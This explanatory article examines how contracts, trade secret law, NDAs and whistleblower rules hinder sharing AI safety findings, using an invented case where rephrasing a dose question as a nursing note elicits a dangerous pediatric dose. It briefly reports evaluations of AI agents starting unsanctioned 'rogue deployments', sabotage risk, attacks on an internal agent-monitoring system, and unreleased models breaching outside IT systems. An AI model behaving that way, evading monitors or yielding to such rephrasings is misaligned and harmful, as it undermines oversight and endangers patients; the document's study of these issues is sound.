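# Legal and confidentiality barriers to sharing AI safety findings

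## AI safety findings and the people who need them

Companies, governments and academic researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems before release and keep learning about them once they are in use. A safety finding is anything they learn about whether a system is safe, including evaluation results, flaws, accidents and near misses. The people who need to act on a finding are often not the ones who made it. A testing company may discover a fault that only the model's developer can fix, or a hospital may notice a wrong answer that other hospitals will soon get too. Contracts, trade secret law, the secrecy rules that bind regulators, antitrust law and the fear of lawsuits can all keep findings from reaching the people who need them. Some of these forbid disclosure. Others only make it seem risky, and a company can also cite them as a reason to withhold findings it would have withheld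 anyway.

### The supply chain

Few AI products come from a single company. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which upstream organisations supply something that materially enables the AI work of downstream ones. It uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The map leaves out private deals, where confidentiality terms are usually found, because public documents don't cover them.

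The developer trains the model and holds the training records, its own test results and the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. It can retrain the model, filter its answers or withdraw a version. But if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, old copies stay in use whatever it does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but do not know how customers will use them.

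A cloud host rents out the computers that run the model and may also sell access to the model. How much of its customers' traffic the host sees depends on the service and the contract. It can suspend a model or a customer but can rarely correct the model itself.

A downstream provider builds a product on someone else's model. It sees its own instructions to the model, its own filters and its users' complaints, and it can change the instructions and filters or switch to another model. But according to *AI Supply Chains* (2025), it cannot probe an upstream model as it would a model built in-house.

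The deployer, such as a clinic or a bank, uses the product in its own work. It has the best idea of the harm a failure would cause, but it may not know about failures that companies further up the supply chain have already found. It can stop using the product or have a person check every answer. Reed and colleagues call the clinic the "user" and reserve "deployer" for the company that adapts the model, but under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, which defines the Act's terms, the clinic is the deployer.

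Evaluators are outside organisations that test a model, usually under a contract with its developer. The contract limits what they see, and they cannot fix the flaws they find, so their work is useful only if they can report their findings. Regulators see what the law lets them demand and what companies volunteer, and some can order a change or warn the public. Rival developers see the least, but they may badly need the findings because their own models may have the same flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of systems for reporting AI flaws, notes that some flaws affect many general-purpose systems at once.

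One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and runs a chatbot on them. When the same firm trains the model and sells the clinic software, its teams can share a finding without a contract restricting them, whereas sharing it between two firms would mean disclosing it to an outsider.

### A dangerous dose

In an invented case, a developer hires an evaluator to test a base model, a general model that other companies adapt for their own products. The evaluator asks in plain words how much of a common medicine to give a small child, and the model answers correctly. But when the evaluator rephrases the question as a half-finished nursing note for the model to complete, it gives a dose several times too high. The evaluator tries the same note on an assistant for clinics, which a downstream provider built on the model and fitted with its own filters, and gets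 the dangerous dose again. No patient is known to have been harmed. The evaluator has signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep specified information secret.

Real models fail in similar ways. *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* (Healey, Lee and colleagues, 2026) put simulated questions from caregivers of children with type 1 diabetes to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and counted how often a model recommended an immediate insulin dose without an adequate warning about insulin still active in the child's body. On the basic question, the rate ranged from 34.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to 98% for the ChatGPT consumer product. The failure became very rare when the question mentioned a recent meal or insulin dose. Because the prompts were synthetic, the study doesn't measure how many families would receive such advice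 or follow it, but it does show that one sentence in a question can determine whether the advice is safe. Answers can also change when the same question is repeated word for word. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) found that the daily antibiotic dose for a single case varied by up to 1,000% between attempts, though it tested free chatbots from mid-2025 that newer models have since overtaken.

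Whether a flaw survives in a finished product is harder to predict. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, put 1,100 high-risk medical questions to 15 models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, gave unsafe answers to 20.7% of them, and a medical model from the same family did so for 22.6%. A medical version of Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, compared with 1.6% for the general version. The questions concern poisoning, overdose and other misuse more than accidental dosing errors, so the rates do not apply to the invented case. They do suggest that neither the developer's test results nor extra medical training is enough to tell whether a clinic product is safe, so someone who knows what to test for has to test the product itself.

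In the medicine case, these are the parties with a use for the news:

| Party | What it needs to hear | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The exact wording, the model version, the settings and the full answers | Reproduce the fault, retrain the model or add a filter, tell its customers |
| Cloud host | The affected version | Suspend that version or move customers to a corrected one |
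| Maker of the clinic product (downstream provider) | The wording and the affected version | Block dose answers at once, then test its own repair |
| Clinic (deployer) | That the product's doses may be wrong, and since when | Stop relying on them and recheck past prescriptions |
| Other downstream providers on the same model | The wording and the affected version | Test products that the evaluator has never seen |
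| Regulator | The products affected, the severity and the state of the repair | Look for the fault elsewhere, warn clinics, order a withdrawal if the law permits |
| Rival developers | The wording | Try it on their own models |

The clinic needs little detail and can act within minutes, but it has no contract with the evaluator and may not know that the evaluator exists. The developer needs far more detail. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they must know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, yet most reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

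### Kinds of finding, and three ways to pass them on

The wrong dose is a flaw, which Longpre and colleagues define as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw can exist without anyone being harmed. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) describe how a flaw can lead to harm. It begins as a hazard, which is a condition of the system. Exposure to the outside world then creates a situation in which something can go wrong. The event that follows is an incident, which is called a near miss if it could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event if it did. The clinic assistant's answer leads to a near miss if a nurse reads it and crosses out the dose, and to a harm event if a child swallows the medicine and falls ill.

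Definitions of an AI incident differ. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" must lead, directly or indirectly, to a consequence such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The nurse's catch and the evaluator's test result would ordinarily fall outside the Act's definition.

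Some safety findings describe a model's abilities rather than its errors. For example, an evaluator may report that a model is very good at breaking into computers, even if it is working exactly as its developer trained it. Incidents can also happen before a product launch. Unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic set off breaches of outside IT systems, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*.

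The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a May brief from an association of six large AI companies, uses timing, direction, purpose and actors to distinguish three activities that people often treat as one. Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions among companies, researchers and governments, so that all of them can learn and prevent harm. Incident reporting follows an event that meets a set threshold. It typically runs one way, from a company to an authority within a deadline, and its purpose is oversight. Incident response happens in real time, mostly inside the affected company, to contain and repair the damage. In the medicine case, the developer would be sharing if it described the wording to its rivals, reporting if it notified an authority after a poisoning, and responding when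 it blocked dose answers that night.

The Frontier Model Forum wants narrow, precise definitions for mandatory reports and would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. Its members are among the companies that would have to file those reports, which is a reason to read the recommendation with some care. But Wei and Heim reach a compatible view after reviewing nine safety-critical industries in the United States. They conclude that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine keep quiet. Under the Forum's approach, news of the dangerous dose may depend largely on voluntary sharing until a patient is harmed. The Forum's members have had a sharing agreement among themselves since March 2025, but it doesn't include clinics.

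### What stops a finding

Findings are often kept secret for good reasons. If the evaluator publishes the wording before the developer has fixed the model, anyone can use that wording, and Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Clinic records may contain patients' details. A report on a model's biological or cyber abilities can serve as instructions for misuse. A developer that has spent heavily on a model also has a fair interest in keeping its training methods from competitors. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes addressing several of these concerns by giving different recipients different information. Only governments would receive the details of how a company develops and deploys its models. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive risk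 assessments and information about incidents and safeguards. An incident report would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods and data, which a clinic does not need when deciding whether to trust a dose.

Legal barriers can also prevent disclosure, and some are stronger than others. A legal prohibition is a rule or contract that makes a particular disclosure unlawful or a breach of contract. For example, if the evaluator's NDA covers test results, the evaluator breaks its contract by warning the clinic. Criminal law can also restrict what evidence people may share. If a model produces sexual images of children, even possessing the images or submitting them as evidence may be illegal, and Longpre and colleagues found that few of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed give any guidance on this. That prohibition applies to the images themselves, not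 to a plain statement that the model produces them.

A legal deterrent is a legal risk that discourages a disclosure the law may well allow. Suppose the developer wants to warn every clinic, but its lawyers object that the warning will be used in court to prove that the company knew of the fault. The company might then not send the warning, even though no rule forbids it. The Frontier Model Forum holds that information sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or liability, and that uncertainty about what they may share makes this worse. Kolt and colleagues observe that a duty to disclose safety tests may also discourage some developers from testing rigorously.

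A company can easily present competitive disadvantage, a commercial concern, as a legal one. Of the four obstacles that Kolt and colleagues list for developers, only liability is plainly a legal risk. Damage to reputation and reluctance to disclose before competitors do are business concerns. Intellectual property is harder to classify. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The law lets the owner take action against others who wrongfully disclose it, but does not stop the owner from disclosing it.

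It is hard to establish how often companies withhold safety findings for commercial reasons. Reed and colleagues think that knowledge of risks stays with individual companies "most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality". Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass flaw reports to competitors, and point to competitive incentives. Both explanations are inferences. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. All but two had a model card, a document that describes the model, but the safety sections frequently gave a general disclaimer without saying how anyone had tested the model or how it had failed. Confidentiality promised to a customer is unlikely to explain this vagueness,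 since anyone can download the models, but fear of liability might.

Removing every restriction on sharing a warning does not guarantee that it reaches the people who need it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) tracked 16,977 models that a public database had flagged for security threats. No law kept anyone from reading these warnings, but 3,757 of the models (22.1%) appeared in the code of at least one open-source project. The researchers also found 419 other models that developers had adapted from flagged ones. A mention in code does not prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw.

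The remedy depends on the barrier. Removing a prohibition requires changing the rule or contract that imposes it. Lawmakers or companies can reduce a deterrent by offering a safe harbor, a promise or law that protects conduct from penalty if it meets stated conditions. Commercial reasons for withholding findings may remain after both are addressed, and overcoming them then takes a duty to disclose or a customer with enough bargaining power to insist. If the developer tells the maker of the clinic product that "confidentiality" prevents it from discussing the evaluation, the maker can sensibly ask whose information is confidential. An NDA that protects the developer's information binds the evaluator, but the developer can still release that information unless it has promised the evaluator or someone else to keep part of it secret.

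## Non-disclosure agreements with evaluators and employees

Evaluators rarely publish their contracts with developers, so outsiders seldom know what a typical NDA forbids. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) reproduces excerpts from the company's agreements with the organisations that test its models before release, all of which sign NDAs. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative. Some passages bind a "Supplier" and another binds a "Receiving Party", so they probably come from different templates, and any one evaluator may have agreed to only some of them.

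### The clauses in OpenAI's agreements

Confidential information includes anything about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the evaluator learns in connection with its work. It also includes the terms of the agreement, so the evaluator can't freely show anyone the confidentiality clause. The "Supplier Work Product" is confidential too. In an evaluation, that would naturally mean the tests, the results and the report, so the evaluator's findings are OpenAI's confidential information from the start.

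The evaluator promises not to disclose this information to others and to use it only for its services to OpenAI. A separate clause lets the evaluator use its work product for non-commercial research, publication and education. OpenAI must approve any publication or disclosure in writing beforehand, and the evaluator may not reveal confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission. In some agreements the evaluator retains this right to use the work, while in others OpenAI licenses it back, which implies that OpenAI owns the work.

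OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Several evaluators have published reports after this review, including Apollo Research, Irregular and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California). But the published clause does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing approval. It also sets no deadline for a response, so an evaluator could wait indefinitely for approval.

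Unreleased models get extra protection. Their outputs are confidential, and so is anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. A launch can lift this restriction, because the test is whether the public has the model on the date when the evaluator proposes to publish. However, the definition covers individual versions and snapshots of a model. OpenAI gives some evaluators early snapshots, and others get models without the usual safeguards. If the public never receives that version, the results stay confidential even after a similar version is released.

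The duty of confidence also ends two years after OpenAI disclosed the information, except for trade secrets, which remain confidential for as long as they are trade secrets. Two years is a long time to delay a warning about a model that its developer may replace within months. The same passage exempts whatever appears in a noncommercial research publication if OpenAI approved it in writing or if it results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. The second exemption is hard to reconcile with the clause that requires approval before any publication, so an evaluator with both clauses in its contract would be wise to ask OpenAI before publishing.

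The remaining exceptions are common in commercial NDAs. Information is not confidential if it was already public, if the evaluator already had it, if a third party rightfully passed it on, or if people with no access to OpenAI's information developed it independently. The evaluator may also make disclosures "required by law or court order", but it must then make diligent efforts to limit what it discloses, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This exception does not cover an evaluator that contacts a regulator on its own initiative.

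### Whom the evaluator may tell about the dose

If the evaluator that found the dangerous dose had signed terms like these with the model's developer, its position would be roughly as follows.

| Recipient | May the evaluator pass on the finding? |
|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, in full |
| Maker of the clinic product, clinics and other downstream providers | Only if the developer approves in writing |
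| Rival developers | Only if the developer approves in writing |
| A regulator with legal power to demand it | Yes, after trying to limit the disclosure and keep it confidential |
| A regulator that has not asked | The excerpts contain no exception, though whistleblower law sometimes provides one |
| The public, through a noncommercial research paper | With approval, and perhaps without it if the tested version is generally available |

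In the last row, the evaluator might be free to publish a paper about the dose under the exception for generally available models. But the exception mentions only publications, so a private call to the clinic could still be a breach, even though it would be quicker and more discreet.

The NDA may also cover the evaluator's test of the clinic assistant. Anyone with an account could have typed the same half-finished nursing note, but this evaluator found the wording while working for the developer. The evaluator can probably use the wording in noncommercial research, but it can't sell a rival developer a test built on it. If a clinic discovers the wrong dose on its own, this NDA doesn't require the clinic to keep it secret. The evaluator may repeat what the clinic tells it, but can't prompt the clinic to look.

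A court might refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who warned of a danger to life, since American courts can set aside contract terms that violate public policy. But the evaluator can't be sure of that before it speaks, and it could also lose access to future models, so even an NDA that might not hold up in court is a strong deterrent. The parties could avoid most of this problem with a clause that requires the developer to warn affected customers within a few days of a serious finding and lets the evaluator warn them if the developer doesn't. OpenAI's published excerpts include no such clause, though it would matter more to the clinic than the right to publish a paper months later.

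### METR's terms

METR has negotiated more freedom than those excerpts allow and has described its arrangements in unusual detail. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and tokens, the units in which they measure use of their models.

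Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports for the company's approval. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what one such review removed from a report on an OpenAI model: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Sato said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, which is somewhat reassuring, but readers have to trust METR on this.

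METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could include in the public report. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

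No company had the right to approve that public report. The companies received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. A company could therefore withhold facts about itself but not veto the conclusion. This is better for readers than OpenAI's published clause, which requires the evaluator to get approval for the whole publication.

A company could also withdraw from the pilot for any reason until it approved the release of any non-public information, and METR would not announce that it had left. Readers therefore can't tell from the report whether the four named companies were the only participants. If a company with alarming results had dropped out, the published findings would look better than the full findings, and nobody outside could correct for the difference.

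### Redaction summary statements

METR addresses the problem of missing facts with a redaction summary statement, a short notice near the top of a report stating whether the company removed anything that mattered to the conclusions. In the Frontier Risk Report's statement, METR reports that it found nothing important among the missing material, apart from redactions noted in the text. METR acknowledges that this judgment was subjective. Companies had removed "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, and METR did not think those removals important enough to mention individually.

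An evaluator can credibly say whether a redacted report misleads only if it has seen what was removed. In October 2025, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a later report on sabotage risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one.

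The most severe test so far of a confidentiality agreement with an evaluator came on November 5, 2026, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing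 the redacted information.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes in more detail what METR had seen. Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with Anthropic researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still got more access than it expected. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

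Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate of 1.3 times or three times the old pace would not have surprised the team. One analysis of benchmark scores gave a figure of about 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Because these ranges are so wide, the conclusion depends heavily on other evidence, much of which the public can't see. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

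### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable, but that some safety information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

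There is good evidence that such access produces findings the public would otherwise miss. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version and called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public text could not have made that comparison. Access has also revealed security flaws. METR's *Updates* record that one of its staff spent three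 weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a researcher from Redwood Research, also found new vulnerabilities.

Developers also have reason to worry about leaks from evaluators. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. According to METR's account of its confidentiality measures, staff refer to each non-public model by an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. Staff may comment on developers only on the basis of public information. They also learn not to confirm even that they lack access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what they do have access to.

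These habits protect secrets, but they probably also slow the spread of safety findings. A METR researcher who finds a dangerous failure in one company's unreleased model can't casually tell a colleague who is testing a competitor's. This barrier is inside the evaluator, one of the few organisations that work with several developers and could notice a flaw their models share.

The harm to independence is harder to measure, but METR has been frank about it. Its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it says this affected both the design of the Frontier Risk Report and individual decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason. It also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands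 by its conclusions. A company that can end the cooperation at any time has influence over an evaluator even without a contractual right to approve the report.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgment, even if evaluators are perfectly independent. The science of losing control of AI is young, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies also don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly check. Outside evaluators therefore can't simply verify claims or audit compliance in the way much of the discussion about them assumes. A financial auditor's short opinion is useful because readers know the accounting rules behind it. AI evaluators have no comparable rules, so a verdict without its evidence gives other researchers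 little to test or improve.

The two objections call for different remedies. Evaluators would be more independent if their contracts barred companies from vetoing conclusions or withdrawing without saying so. But the evidence would still be hidden unless someone other than the evaluator could see it.

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to request the unredacted METR assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4, saying that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026)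 replied the same day, in a letter of the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish information does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential.

Byrne's argument is stronger, at least on the reasons White gave. Giving a parliamentary committee a confidential copy would add some risk of a leak, but the committee does not build AI models. White also cited no law or contract in the letter that stops Anthropic from sharing its own information. METR may be unable to hand over the evidence without breaking its agreement, whereas Anthropic is choosing not to share it. Anthropic's motive may be partly about safety, since its chief executive has called for slower progress and the redacted details could help rivals speed up. Those details are also valuable to the company, which was preparing to sell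 shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell which motive explains each redaction without reading the redacted passages.

METR's terms would be of limited use in the medicine case. They would let the evaluator publish its own conclusions and announce that important evidence was missing. However, the developer could redact the wrong dose, which is non-public until someone releases it. The announcement would help readers judge the report, but a nurse still wouldn't know which answer to ignore.

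### Employees and exit agreements

A developer's staff often see failed tests before any evaluator does, and they sign NDAs too. Some also sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. It can restrict more speech than an NDA, because criticism based entirely on public facts may still break it.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to accept lifelong non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. Those who refused risked losing company equity they had already earned. The terms also barred those who signed from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

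Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision allowing it to do so should not have been in its documents. Within weeks OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual. The episode shows that a term can silence people even if the company never enforces it, because few people would risk their equity on the assumption that it won't.

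### What whistleblower law overrides

A company can't use an NDA to block every report to the authorities. In the United States, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the engineering contractor KBR paid a $130,000 penalty over a form that warned employees of discipline if they discussed internal investigations without approval, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the form had stopped from reporting. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI, alleging that its agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities.

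The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects an individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection is not limited to employees, so an evaluator's staff could rely on it. But it gives immunity only under trade secret law, so a developer might still try to sue for breach of contract. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code bars employers from adopting or enforcing a policy that stops employees from reporting to a government agency what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law.

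All three protections depend on suspected lawbreaking, but a dangerous AI system may not violate any law. In an open letter in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is insufficient because many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticizing them over risks, and to let staff raise concerns with the public when no adequate anonymous process exists.

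European rules protect whistleblowers somewhat more than American ones do. British law voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, and a disclosure about danger to someone's health or safety can qualify even if no law was broken. The EU's whistleblower directive covers self-employed people and contractors' staff as well as employees, and it permits public disclosure in some cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger. The EU AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act. An evaluator's employee in the EU may therefore have a route to the public that an American counterpart lacks, if the dangerous dose points to a breach.

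### SB 53 and the federal bill

California tried to protect employees who report dangers as well as illegal acts in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose models, may not use a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a breach of the Act's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. They also may not retaliate against the employee for such a report. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

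Under SB 53, a covered employee is someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer or a customer support worker who comes across a problem may not qualify. Contractors and outside evaluators do not qualify, although an earlier draft included contractors and unpaid advisers. Winshell (2025) criticises these late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. That title overstates the problem, because any employee in California who reports a suspected breach of SB 53 to the government can still rely on section 1102.5. The people left without protection are mainly those who know of a serious danger that breaks no law.

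The Act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it must take one of a few listed forms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. The wrong dose for a child would almost certainly fall outside this definition. Even a covered employee may report only to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem, and has no right under the Act to warn the clinic.

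The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that Republican Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties, would protect more people. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, but not clinics or other customers. They could report security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The last category has no 50-victim threshold, so an employee who saw the developer ignore the dangerous dose might well qualify. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 1792*, a worker could take the warning to Congress, the Justice Department or a superior, and could win reinstatement and double back pay after retaliation.

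Supporters see the AI Whistleblower Protection Act partly as a remedy for contracts that deter whistleblowers. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, argues that companies' alleged use of restrictive severance agreements and NDAs discourages people from approaching the federal government. It also announced that 22 groups had backed the bill. Existing law already overrides some of those contracts, but an employee would need a lawyer to work out which. A single federal rule written for AI would be easier to understand and trust.

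The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on May 15, 2025, the day it was introduced. Legisletter still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

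## Legal risks for researchers who test without a contract

Anyone with an ordinary account can test a chatbot. Suppose a pharmacist types in a half-finished nursing note and the chatbot responds with a dangerous dose. The pharmacist hasn't signed an NDA, so they can usually tell clinics, journalists and rival developers what the chatbot answered. Most of the legal risk comes from the testing, but that risk also discourages disclosure, because publishing a result reveals who ran the test.

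### Terms of service and suspended accounts

The pharmacist accepted the company's terms of service to open the account, and such terms normally list forbidden uses. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading developers' terms prohibited much of what safety testing involves, such as getting around a model's safeguards or prompting it for abusive content. A company can respond to a breach by closing the account or suing. Asking for a dose probably breaks no rule, but trying hundreds of rewordings to get past the clinic product's filter might.

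Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its product plagiarised existing images, and gave no warning or reason. Suspended researchers can lose hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and opening a new account is hard when the company has blocked their credit card and email address. The paper withholds details of most other cases to protect researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't judge whether those suspensions were justified.

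Some researchers respond by choosing milder tests or by sharing results only with close contacts. The evidence comes from informal conversations among safety researchers, so it can't show how common the problem is, and it leaves out anyone who gave up the work entirely. Researchers also favour models they can download, because using them doesn't require an account that a company could suspend. As a result, some products that clinics can use only through a company's servers get less independent testing.

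### Computer misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It carries criminal penalties and allows some civil lawsuits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a researcher who uses a valid account to ask an AI system unwelcome questions is probably not hacking. The Court did not settle whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

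The risk grows once a company tells someone to stop. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures, a small social media company, had broken the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A researcher who opens a second account after a suspension is therefore in a much weaker legal position than one who only broke a usage policy.

Since 2022 the Department of Justice has had a policy against charging people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it defines that research as testing for security flaws. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A wrong dose is not a security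 flaw in the usual sense, because nobody has broken into anything. The pharmacist may therefore have less assurance against prosecution than someone who probes the developer's servers for a way in.

The CFAA affects researchers who test without a contract mainly by deterring them. The researchers whom Longpre and colleagues describe as targets of CFAA claims worked in conventional computer security. The paper's closest AI example is OpenAI's response to a copyright suit by The New York Times, in which the company alleged that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking. OpenAI made the allegation in its own defense and was not suing a safety researcher, but a cautious university lawyer would still take it into account.

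### The request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. Congress passed it in 1998 to fight digital piracy. Because copyright protects software, researchers worried that the law might also apply to evading an AI system's filters or usage limits. A company can sue over a violation, and a wilful violation for commercial gain can be a crime.

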